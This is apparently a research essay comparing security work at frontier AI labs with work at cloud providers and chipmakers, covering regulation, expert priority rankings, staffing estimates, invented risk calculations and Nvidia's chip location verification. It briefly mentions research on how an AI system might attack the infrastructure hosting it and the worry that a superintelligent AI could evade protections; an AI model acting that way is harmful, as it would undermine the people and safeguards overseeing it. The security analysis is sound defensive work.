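SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties and must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers "by internal or external parties." This wording covers a cloud provider's technicians whether they count as internal or external. "Unreleased" presumably includes the weights of models like Claude, which customers can use but not download.

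SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A lab has to describe its practices and follow them, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is small compared with the cost of rebuilding a data center. Anthropic handles SB 53 in documents separate from its RSP, so breaking a promise in the RSP wouldn't automatically break the law. The law does forbid materially false statements about whether a company follows its official framework.

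A neocloud that trains no frontier model has no duties under SB 53. A cloud company that does train one, such as Google, has to describe how it protects its own models, but not the models it hosts for Anthropic.

#### The European Union

The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. This duty falls on the "provider," which in the Act means the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. If Amazon fails to host Claude securely, Anthropic is still responsible for Claude's security under this rule.

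The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have signed it. Signatories must state which attackers they defend against, and these must include insiders. The code's measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could reach the weights, limits on who may enter data centers, and confidential computing where appropriate. Developers can use other measures that work equally well.

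A lab that rents its servers can't do most of this alone. It needs the cloud company to vet technicians and control who enters the building, so the code could push labs to demand more from providers in their contracts. From August 2026, the Commission was due to have the power to fine developers under these rules up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A different EU law, the NIS2 directive, regulates cloud providers directly. It requires cloud companies and data-center operators to manage security risks, including those from suppliers and staff, and to report serious incidents. National authorities can inspect them and impose fines. The same rules apply to a bank's data and a frontier model's weights, so a cloud company could comply and still be easy for a state to steal weights from. Still, NIS2 is the clearest case where a public authority can demand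 better security from a provider itself.

#### US federal law

No federal law appears to set a security standard for privately held frontier weights. The Commerce Department came close to setting one in January 2025, with a rule that would have restricted exports of the most advanced closed weights and attached security conditions to many overseas data centers. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

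Federal trade-secret law applies to cloud employees who steal weights, as it applied to Linwei Ding at Google. Executives who ordered a theft could also go to prison. The threat of prosecution probably deters the scenario Habryka described, but the law doesn't require a cloud company to hire guards, install updates or look for intruders.

### What the providers promise for frontier AI

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia published their own frontier AI policies in 2025, after an international summit in Seoul where companies agreed to write them. They wrote these policies for the models they build, so the policies are much less useful to a lab that rents their machines or buys their chips.

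Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework presents the Nitro System as one of the protections for Amazon's models. Labs that rent similar servers benefit from the same engineering, but they must rely on Amazon's service terms for any legal promise. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework calls for security against most cybercrime groups and insider threats once a model reaches a high level of risk, but it doesn't extend that promise to every model in Microsoft's data centers. Nvidia's policy covers how the company assesses risks from its own AI models but includes little about what an accelerator must do to protect another company's weights.

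Cloud companies may well protect their customers better than these documents require, because they have strong commercial reasons to and answer to thousands of other customers with sensitive data. But the policies give outsiders no standard for judging how Amazon hosts Claude or Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models.

### Who can hold a provider to a standard?

The lab has the most direct power, through its contract with the provider. Anthropic requires a designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to review major contracts for consistency with its policy. That person could insist on background checks for technicians, access to logs and the right to inspect sites. Anthropic may still find it hard to enforce these terms, since it can't easily leave its big cloud agreements.

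Anthropic plans to let independent experts read nearly complete versions of some risk reports and publish their opinions. These reviewers could criticize how Anthropic deals with its cloud providers, but they would have no right to enter a provider's building. Anthropic may also withhold details from the public version of a report to honor its contracts with other companies, and those details could include security problems at a cloud provider.

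A provider's employees have few formal ways to report a security problem outside their company. Anthropic's process for reporting breaches of its policy is for Anthropic staff. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who work for frontier developers and whose job is to address the most serious safety risks, so it does not cover a firmware engineer at a neocloud that trains no frontier model. General whistleblower laws may protect that engineer for reporting a crime or a regulatory violation. But if the engineer finds that too many people can open the racks holding a lab's weights, the employer may not have broken any law, and the lab may be the only outside party with a right to demand a fix.

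## Expert rankings and career advice on where security people are scarce

Nobody appears to have measured directly whether one more engineer would help more at a frontier lab or at one of its providers. The closest evidence is expert rankings of security projects, along with what funders and career advisers have written about which skills are hardest to find. The rankings could be useful, since O’Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Expert Survey* that uncertainty about which technical research to pursue was partly holding back work on AI reliability and security.

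### How 14 experts ranked 68 projects

Gekker and colleagues, most of whom work for Irregular or RAND, published an agenda for AI security in July 2026. They invited 30 people to interviews, five of whom took part, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Then 14 experts met in a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants suggested more projects, the researchers merged duplicates, and each participant rated the projects' importance from 1 to 5. The final list had 68 projects.

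The researchers converted ratings of 1 to 5 into scores of −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions in the scoring guide. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4, and a project's average depends mostly on how many people gave it a 5.

Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for similar projects already under way. Gekker and colleagues combined the results in a formula:

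cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

The formula divides the credit equally. If three groups are already working on something, a fourth gets a quarter of the credit.

These are the ten priorities with the highest importance scores. The last column is a rough judgment based on the project descriptions and isn't part of the ranking.

| Rank | Priority | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Role of providers and chipmakers |
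|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | US strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 | Small |
| 2 | Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports | 46.75 | 0.14 | Some, since they see attacks on their own systems |
| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 | Small |
| 4 | Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | Essential |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | 0.12 | Small |
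| 6 | Public-private security partnerships | 38.50 | 0.17 | Some, where they supply secure sites |
| 7 | Methods for auditing AI companies | 36.83 | 1.74 | Some, since auditors may need to enter their sites |
| 8 | Tamper-proof module for weights | 35.54 | 0.03 | Essential |
| 9 | Mathematical proofs of security | 35.20 | 0.03 | Some, for their own hardware and software |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | Small |

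The second priority combines three of the workshop's projects, and the table gives the scores of the one rated most important. Merging them moved the weight module up from ninth place to eighth.

### Two priorities that need clouds or chipmakers

Only confidential computing and the weight module clearly depend on providers or chipmakers. For example, adding memory encryption to an accelerator requires a chipmaker. Think tanks can do some of the other work, such as drafting a deterrence strategy.

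Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to inference for real customers, but they don't say how far either project has got. They suggest that practitioners join these projects, though career advice in this field rarely points people towards cloud companies. They also suggest work elsewhere, such as creating a common format for attestations or measuring how much the protection slows models down.

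The weight module is further off. According to Gekker and colleagues, leading firms estimate that developing hardware that resists tampering by a state would take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Either an established chipmaker or a new company could build it, so its high rank isn't necessarily a reason to join Nvidia.

Both projects have very low cost-effectiveness scores. Confidential computing's 0.02 is the lowest of the 20 scores that Gekker and colleagues list. The highest, 2.29, is for an online hub of AI security resources, which scored only 8.75 for importance but should be much easier to set up. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* notes that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

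The low score is a weak argument against a job in confidential computing. The formula estimates the value of starting another project, and it gives a small research group the same weight as Nvidia's whole program. An engineer who joins Nvidia's program isn't starting a new project, so the score doesn't measure what that engineer would add. However, the researchers could count only public projects. Chipmakers and cloud providers presumably do a lot of this work in private, and counting it would lower the score further.

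The importance scores are also sensitive to individual ratings. Confidential computing's average is consistent with 11 raters, of whom four gave it a 5 and seven gave it a 4. If one of the four had given it a 4 instead, the average would have dropped to about 34.5 and the project would have fallen from fourth place to ninth, so its exact rank means little. But the experts agreed about it more than about almost any other project, and apparently none rated it below 4. RAND's experts also strongly supported confidential computing in 2024, so there is fairly good evidence that specialists think it matters.

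Some work that ranked lower on importance also concerns providers. The ten most cost-effective priorities include studying how an AI system might attack the infrastructure that hosts it, and stricter government background checks for people with access to sensitive AI systems. Gekker and colleagues describe the checks as covering AI labs' employees and contractors. As in the dispute over Anthropic's policy, it is unclear whether this would include a cloud company's technicians.

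### Who could profit from the ranking

Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of their recommendations, including those on audits, security standards, public-private partnerships and simulated attacks on AI companies, could expand the market for Irregular's services. Two of Irregular's founders co-wrote the agenda and own shares in the company, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents and could benefit from the recommendations about agents.

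RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to check whether the method favored these companies. The declared conflicts don't directly concern confidential computing or the weight module, so those two rankings are a little easier to trust. But half of the workshop's participants came from industry, and readers can't tell whether any of them design chips or run data centers.

### Chaver's count of people

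In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver listed the organizations working on each security problem that could contribute to a global catastrophe and estimated how many people at each organization contribute. She calls her investigation "relatively shallow." She works at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, but the opinions are her own.

Her shortlist has five neglected problems: protecting models from theft and tampering, controlling who can use them, checking what computing power is used for, working safely with AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and stopping AI systems that run without permission. She estimates that about 120 people have done significant work on these problems, equivalent to 40 to 60 people working full time. The 120 figure is roughly the midpoint of her estimates for the separate problems, which add up to between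 88 and 150 people.

She estimates that only 30 to 40 people work on protecting weights and algorithms from theft, and one to five on AI systems that run without permission, compared with 150 to 200 on protecting critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks. She warns that she probably missed independent and private research.

These numbers can't include most of the security staff at clouds and chipmakers. Microsoft alone has said its security program had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. Chaver was looking for people who had made significant progress on these problems in relation to existential risk. An Amazon engineer who improves Nitro for every customer probably wouldn't qualify, even if the work also protects Claude. Her count is good evidence that few people approach security with existential risk in mind, but only weak evidence of how many already help protect frontier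 weights.

#### Hyperscalers as a source of talent

Chaver thinks a shortage of mid-career security engineers from frontier labs, hyperscalers or national security is part of the field's main bottleneck. She also sees a need for people who know AI infrastructure and hardware in depth, and for people who can write standards or persuade companies and governments to adopt them. Anthropic asks in its job adverts for people who have managed or guarded data centers at hyperscaler scale, which supports her point about hyperscalers.

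She mostly treats hyperscalers as places to recruit from. She calls security work at a frontier lab the most direct way to address these problems and encourages others to join research groups or start new organizations. She doesn't estimate what a hyperscaler that hosts frontier weights loses when one of its engineers leaves.

By her own account, progress does require people at providers and chipmakers. A research group proposes a solution, a technical organization develops it, and then industry adopts it. One of her examples is location verification, a way to check where a chip is. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, first promoted the idea publicly, and Nvidia later developed it as a feature.

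Chaver also hopes that people with hardware experience will develop security mechanisms for data centers instead of monitoring software for labs. She doesn't say who should employ them, but clouds and chipmakers are obvious candidates.

She lists several objections to security work in general, including that a superintelligent AI might evade any protection and that better security could help concentrate power or provoke a preemptive strike. These objections apply to labs and providers alike, so they don't help someone choose between the two.

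### The 80,000 Hours reviews

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers, published the career review *AI security* in 2026. It thinks the whole field is short of people, with the most acute demand in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. Verification here means checking that companies and governments follow rules on AI, for example by tracking advanced chips. People who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of modern AI are also rare.

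The review's list of top organizations includes no cloud providers or chipmakers as such, though they seem like natural places to work in two of these areas because they run most of the infrastructure and design most of the hardware. The list consists of frontier AI companies, government institutes, research groups such as RAND, the security company Irregular, and smaller nonprofits. Google DeepMind is on it, and its parent company owns a large cloud, but listing DeepMind isn't the same as recommending a job at Google Cloud.

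80,000 Hours may have left these employers out without comparing them with labs. It focuses on preventing catastrophes and sets aside most conventional cybersecurity, and many jobs at a hyperscaler look conventional from outside. It also gives no vacancy figures to support its view of the shortages, so readers can't tell whether labs and nonprofits have most of the unfilled jobs or whether clouds and chipmakers are just as short of people.

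80,000 Hours' older review *AI hardware*, from about 2023, does list Nvidia, other semiconductor firms and cloud providers as possible employers, and recommends them "mainly for developing career capital", meaning skills, connections and credentials. 80,000 Hours warns that such work could unintentionally speed up AI progress. That warning applies more to people who make chips faster than to people who secure chip firmware. The review is mainly for people who want to use hardware expertise in policy and research, though it also mentions developing new hardware security features and doing safety-oriented work within industry.

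### The advice in 2019

The idea of training at a big technology company goes back at least to 2019, when Zabel and Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote advice for people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and biology. Their best guess was that these people should train in a top industry team, such as Google's, or perhaps at an intelligence agency, such as the NSA in the US or GCHQ in Britain. Trainees could then move to organizations working on those risks. The people they consulted disagreed about this advice.

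Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand at the time at about three to 15 such specialists, mostly in AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years, and could plausibly exceed 75. If Chaver's estimate of 40 to 60 full-time equivalents is about right, the field has already passed 25. The comparison is rough, because Chaver counted people already working, while Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated how many people organizations would want.

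They had also experienced the shortage themselves, as Open Philanthropy had been looking for a security expert without success since February 2018. But they thought this was partly because the job was unusual, they knew little about the field, and large technology companies offered better-known jobs. The search, still unsuccessful in 2019, is therefore weak evidence about shortages at today's labs or cloud providers.

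Advisers have much more reason now than in 2019 to think of a cloud company as a place where a frontier model would need protection, because labs have since committed hundreds of billions of dollars to rented computing capacity.

### A small circle of advisers

Much of this advice is similar, but the sources aren't independent. In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours thanks Chaver, who works for the funder that once employed Zabel and Muehlhauser. Those two had discussed their reasoning with 80,000 Hours staff. The review also recommends RAND and Irregular, whose researchers led the July agenda, and Redwood Research, where another of the agenda's authors works.

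These advisers have close ties to labs and nonprofits, so they are likely to hear about shortages there first. They could easily miss a shortage of firmware engineers at CoreWeave, or of people at Nvidia who can fix a flaw in a chip's startup checks.

None of these sources tracks what security engineers achieved over their careers. A useful study could compare engineers who left hyperscalers for labs with similar engineers who stayed, and record which protections each group put into use. This would be difficult because companies keep much of their security work secret. The nearest thing to a career history is a comment under the 2019 post by Zabel and Muehlhauser, from a reader whom the post had prompted to apply for a six-month security rotation at Google and who was about to start.

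## How a job at a cloud or chipmaker compares with security work inside a lab

There are no records of what security engineers achieve in each place, so a comparison has to start from what each job lets them do. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) recommend lab jobs that protect model weights. They think such a job can reduce risk even if the company as a whole makes AI more dangerous, and they point out that people inside a lab have better access to the systems they want to make safer. There seems to be no equally thorough review of security jobs at clouds or chipmakers.

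### Reach, attention and influence

The main attraction of security work at a cloud provider or chipmaker is that it can protect many companies, while an engineer at a lab protects one company's models. Repairing a flaw in Amazon's Nitro System protects Anthropic along with Amazon's other customers, and a better startup check in an Nvidia accelerator could help most frontier labs.

A new protection helps only if customers use it, though. Confidential computing, for example, slows training. Nvidia's engineers can reduce the slowdown, but someone at the lab still has to persuade colleagues to accept what remains.

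Lab security staff also spend much more of their time on frontier systems than staff at a large cloud do. A cloud engineer who never thinks about Claude still protects it if Claude runs on the layer they secure. The difference matters more when a lab needs something that banks and retailers don't, such as a network that can encrypt traffic among thousands of accelerators. An engineer who rarely deals with labs may not notice that need, or may rank it below requests from larger groups of customers.

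Security engineers at a lab influence different decisions from those at a provider or chipmaker. A lab's security staff can argue against sending the weights to a poorly protected site, which may do more good than spending months improving that site's security. They can also help choose providers and negotiate contracts. Staff at a provider or chipmaker can help decide things that a lab can only request, such as who may open a rack or which circuits go into the next chip.

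### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a thief stealing a lab's weights is 20 percent through the lab itself, 10 percent through its cloud provider and 2 percent through a flaw in the chip. Nobody knows the real numbers.

The weights stay safe only if none of the three paths is compromised. If the three risks are independent, the chance of that is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 70.6 percent, which leaves a total risk of about 29.4 percent. The table shows how the total risk changes if an engineer halves the risk on one path.

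| Path that the engineer improves | Total yearly risk for one lab | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4% | – |
| Lab (20% to 10%) | 20.6% | 8.8 points |
| Provider (10% to 5%) | 25.5% | 3.9 points |
| Chip (2% to 1%) | 28.7% | 0.7 points |

For a single lab, the lab's engineer does more than twice as much good as the provider's. But if three such labs rent from the same provider, the provider's fix removes a total of 11.8 points across them, compared with 8.8 for a fix at one lab. The chipmaker's fix would have to reach 13 labs to remove more than the fix at one lab.

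Adding up the points this way treats three stolen models as three times as bad as one. That may be wrong if the main danger is a hostile state getting *any* frontier model. Suppose a break-in at the provider, or a flaw in the chip, exposes all three labs at once, while each lab's own weaknesses are separate. The chance that at least one lab loses its weights is then 54.8 percent. The provider's fix lowers this by only 2.5 points, because a thief can still attack the three labs directly. A fix at one lab lowers it by 5.6 points, so the lab's engineer now reduces the risk more than the provider's.

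### If the thief picks the easiest path

The calculation also assumes that someone tries every path. A thief who knows all the defenses and gets only one attempt would go through the lab and succeed 20 percent of the time. The provider's fix would not reduce that risk, because the thief would not have used the provider's path anyway. The lab's fix would cut it from 20 to 10 percent.

Security work at the provider becomes valuable once the labs have improved their own security. If each lab cut a thief's chance of succeeding through the lab to 4 percent, the thief would switch to the provider and succeed 10 percent of the time. Halving that 10 percent would then lower the risk of theft by 5 percentage points for every lab that rents from the provider.

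Which model is more accurate depends mostly on how many attackers there are and how freely they can choose their route. A bribed technician can't switch to a lab engineer's account, and a criminal who buys a stolen password can only reach the systems it unlocks. The independent model is fairly realistic when there are many such attackers with different opportunities, or when a patient state fails at the lab, escapes notice and tries the provider next. The easiest-path model suits an attacker who has studied the target well and can't risk a second attempt, perhaps because the first would put everyone on alert. Real states are probably somewhere in between, since they can prepare for years but may misjudge a provider's internal controls.

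If the provider stores only encrypted weights and the lab keeps the key, a thief might have to break into both. With the same invented numbers, the theft would succeed 2 percent of the time (0.20 × 0.10), and halving either number would cut the risk to 1 percent. The two engineers would therefore be equally useful to a single lab, but the provider's engineer would be more useful overall if a second lab rented from the same provider.

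Buildings and chips take years to change, so someone who expects labs to fix their own weaknesses by 2029 has a good reason to start on the provider's weaknesses now. This is true even though the easiest-path model might seem to favor working at a lab until the labs are secure, then moving to a provider.

### Would the work happen anyway?

Banks and governments already pay clouds for security, so much of this work would happen whoever took the job. 80,000 Hours and Koehler discuss a similar argument about harmful jobs at labs, that someone else would do the harm anyway, but don't find it very convincing. They argue that an employer's offer is some evidence that you would do the job better than the next candidate, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest labs are short of talent. They also think replaceability is usually too hard to model to rely on it much.

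Their reply also holds for useful jobs, though the evidence of a shortage is weaker at the clouds, where base pay is often lower. Despite commercial demand, some neoclouds have left known flaws unfixed for years. That demand also mostly funds the security that ordinary customers want. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against physical attacks, for instance, and few retailers are likely to ask for a room that blocks leaked radio signals. An engineer who pushes for protection against state attackers probably adds more than one who speeds up routine updates.

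Labs also have strong commercial reasons to protect their models, and they too would hire somebody else. So this objection lowers the value of both jobs and doesn't clearly favor either.

#### Small influence in a large company

One engineer at Amazon or Microsoft has little say over what the company does. 80,000 Hours and Koehler advise against joining a frontier lab mainly to influence its culture or decisions, though they think influence is easier at a smaller company. Their advice presumably applies even more to companies as large as Amazon and Microsoft.

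A small share of a large improvement can still be worth having. In the invented example with three labs, an engineer responsible for a fifth of one lab's fix removes about 1.8 points, while an engineer responsible for a tenth of the provider's fix removes about 1.2. If five labs rented from the provider, the second engineer would remove slightly more than the first. An engineer at a young neocloud might both have a large share of the work and protect more than one lab, so these companies could be unusually good places to work despite their weaknesses.

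### Faster AI and more concentrated power

Security work can speed up AI development. Customers buy more computing capacity when they trust it, and some security features have other uses. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, for example, checks whether anyone has tampered with a chip's firmware, and Nvidia also promotes it as a way to find idle chips and put them to use.

As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours and Koehler suggest avoiding work whose main effects include faster progress toward AI that could transform the world. They think most lab jobs have this effect but security jobs are less likely to. Security engineering at a cloud provider should usually pass this test too. Preventing theft also denies a rival a shortcut, and some protections slow training. It is less clear whether a job passes if it mostly involves reducing the overhead of confidential computing, because that makes the protection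 easier to accept but also frees up chips.

Another objection is that if nobody can steal the best models, the few companies and governments that control them keep their advantage. Spying can also show a government that its rival is far behind, which gives it less reason to rush. But the thieves who can break into a frontier lab are mostly states and organized criminals, so theft is a poor way to share power with everyone else.

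Controls built into chips could concentrate power more directly than a locked data center does. A country that imports its accelerators can't easily check what the maker, or the maker's government, can switch off. Engineers at a chipmaker may build such controls into every chip of a design, so their work could concentrate power much more than that of engineers at a lab. They can reduce this risk by arguing for designs in which no single person or company holds all the keys.

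### How a think tank's idea became an Nvidia product

Chip location verification, which deals with smuggling rather than stolen weights, shows how an idea from outside can depend on a chipmaker's engineers. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to China, but officials have no reliable way to find out where a chip goes after it is sold.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared several ways to check a chip's location and found those based on signal delay the most promising. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains how they work. Trusted "landmark" servers around the world send signals to the chip and time its replies. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond and nothing is faster, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500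 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. GPS would be less reliable, because people can fake its signals and the real ones often don't get through a data center's walls.

A think tank could in principle set up the landmarks. But the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, to show that the reply didn't come from another computer close to the landmark, and the chipmaker controls that key and the firmware that uses it. In 2025, Bill Foster, a US congressman who used to design chips, told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology, and independent experts agreed.

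#### What Nvidia released

In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that the software would use the chip's confidential-computing features and time its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to support Blackwell chips first because they have better attestation features than earlier generations.

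The product became generally available in 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia offers it for free and presents it mainly as a tool for monitoring the health of large numbers of chips. It also checks the firmware of Blackwell and Vera Rubin accelerators every day, which could help a provider notice tampering on machines that hold a lab's weights.

The think tank's idea did reach a product, but the service can do little against a determined smuggler, who can choose not to install it. Nvidia has stressed that the service is optional and that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. It had commercial reasons to do so, since China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned the company about back doors.

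#### Who gets to say what is feasible

US lawmakers may demand more through the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting smuggling. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. In that version, location signals are one of about four options, and the Commerce Department would choose. Another is periodic inspections, which Rehman, who has no legal background, thinks should be random so that nobody can hide chips beforehand.

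The requirement covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law, so whoever can tell the government what is feasible has a lot of influence. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Foster says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia describing software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop," so Foster's account is at least plausible.

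The act is one of three chip-security bills that could become part of the annual defense bill. On December 3, Senate Banking chair Tim Scott signaled support for adding a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

This history is good evidence that outsiders need vendor engineers, but weaker evidence that one more engineer at Nvidia would have made a difference. If Foster is right, the engineers already knew how to do it, and the obstacle was the company's unwillingness. A security engineer could still have built a prototype earlier or given managers an honest estimate of the difficulty.

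Location verification also needs more technical work. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key and defeat the check. They propose recognizing each chip by the characteristics of its hardware instead. Their method was up to 100 percent accurate in small tests, but making it work across a huge fleet would probably require the chipmaker's help.

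Location checks could also lead to stronger controls. *Location Verification for AI Chips* raises the possibility that regulators could one day lock chips remotely, and Foster plans a bill that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs. An intruder might be able to use the same controls to shut down a lab's cluster, so security engineers would have to protect them at least as carefully as the model weights.

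### If AI takes over the job

AI may soon do much of what security engineers do now. It could, for example, write mathematical proofs that software is secure, like those Amazon has for part of Nitro. Experts need a lot of time to write such proofs by hand, so companies usually reserve them for their most critical code. If AI made them quick to write, companies could check much more of their software this way.

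Each proof covers only what someone chose to prove, though. A proof that a program can't crash with a memory error, for instance, wouldn't show that the chip running it works correctly or that nobody has attached a device to the server's memory.

Automation affects labs and providers alike, because both employ people to review code. Factory visits, data-center repairs and arguments with chip designers should take longer to automate, and providers and chipmakers have more of this work. AI tools could also make some of their engineers more valuable. Much data-center firmware is private, so outsiders can't verify it as they can an open-source library. An engineer with access could use AI to check code that would never have justified so much human effort, and every customer would benefit.

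How soon the work improves security matters to people who expect their jobs to last only two or three more years. Securing a neocloud's management controllers could help within months, while a new circuit might not reach a data center for years.

### Moving between the two

Someone who starts at a chipmaker or cloud provider can probably move to a lab later. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Platform Hardware Security* advertises an Anthropic job building secure startup and attestation systems, which is similar to work that CoreWeave and Nvidia hire for. Smaller companies want similar skills. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Hardware Engineer* advertises a job at Lucid Computing, which is working on hardware that lets outsiders verify AI computations.

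80,000 Hours thinks some people with hardware careers can also move directly into senior policy or research positions. In mid-2023, its older review counted only about 10 to 20 people working full-time on governing computing power because of existential risk, excluding forecasters.

Frontier labs are also among the best places to learn about AI and meet the people who shape it, according to 80,000 Hours and Koehler. But they warn that generous pay can make it hard to leave, and that governments or independent evaluators may distrust someone who still owns shares in a lab. Nvidia and the cloud providers also pay partly in shares, so their employees may be tempted to stay too. 80,000 Hours suggests saving more than usual while the salary is high, so that a later pay cut is easier to accept.

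Few people who have done both jobs appear to have compared them in public. The closest testimony comes from people 80,000 Hours and Koehler consulted, some of whom warned that a lab's culture can change your views for reasons you wouldn't endorse, but they weren't comparing labs with cloud providers. The product lead for Fleet Intelligence previously worked at IBM, the research organization MITRE, SanDisk and several startups, according to Nvidia's *Christian Shrauder*. This career shows that ordinary security and cloud experience can lead to a job turning a policy idea into a product, but not whether that job does more good than one at a lab.

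Candid accounts may be rare partly because security staff can't discuss their work. Labs have also discouraged criticism at times. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. An applicant may learn more from a private conversation with someone who has moved between a lab and a cloud provider or chipmaker.

### Which jobs come closest to lab work

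The same job title can mean protecting a frontier training cluster or a retailer's website, so the rough judgments in the table are based on the work itself.

| Closeness to lab security | Jobs at providers and chipmakers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very close | Confidential computing for a lab's models; security design for accelerators that labs use; server security at a neocloud that hosts a lab | The work directly limits who can reach frontier weights |
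| Fairly close | Isolation of virtual servers; key management; insider investigations; power and cooling security at a site used by a lab | The work protects labs among other customers, or mainly prevents sabotage |
| Distant | Incident response for ordinary customers; guarding sites without AI clusters; general factory inspections | Any benefit to frontier AI is small or indirect |

A distant job can still be good training. It just shouldn't count as a substitute for work at a lab. Jobs in the middle row are the hardest to judge from an advert, so the interview matters most for them. These questions should help:

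- **Do frontier models run on the systems this team protects?** If the employer can't name its customers, it may still be able to say whether the team covers large training clusters.
- **Does the team treat the company's own technicians and administrators as possible attackers?** A team that worries only about outsiders leaves open the paths that a lab can't close by itself.
- **What happened the last time the team wanted to delay a product?** A specific example of a delay or a redesign is better evidence of influence than a promise that everyone takes security seriously.
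- **When will this work reach machines that customers use?** For a chip, ask whether the design is still open to change.
- **Who at the labs talks to this team?** Regular contact makes it more likely that the team knows what the labs need and that they will switch on what it builds.
- **What will the team leave undone if it can't fill the job?** If the answer is a protection that no other customer has asked for, the new hire could make an unusually large difference.
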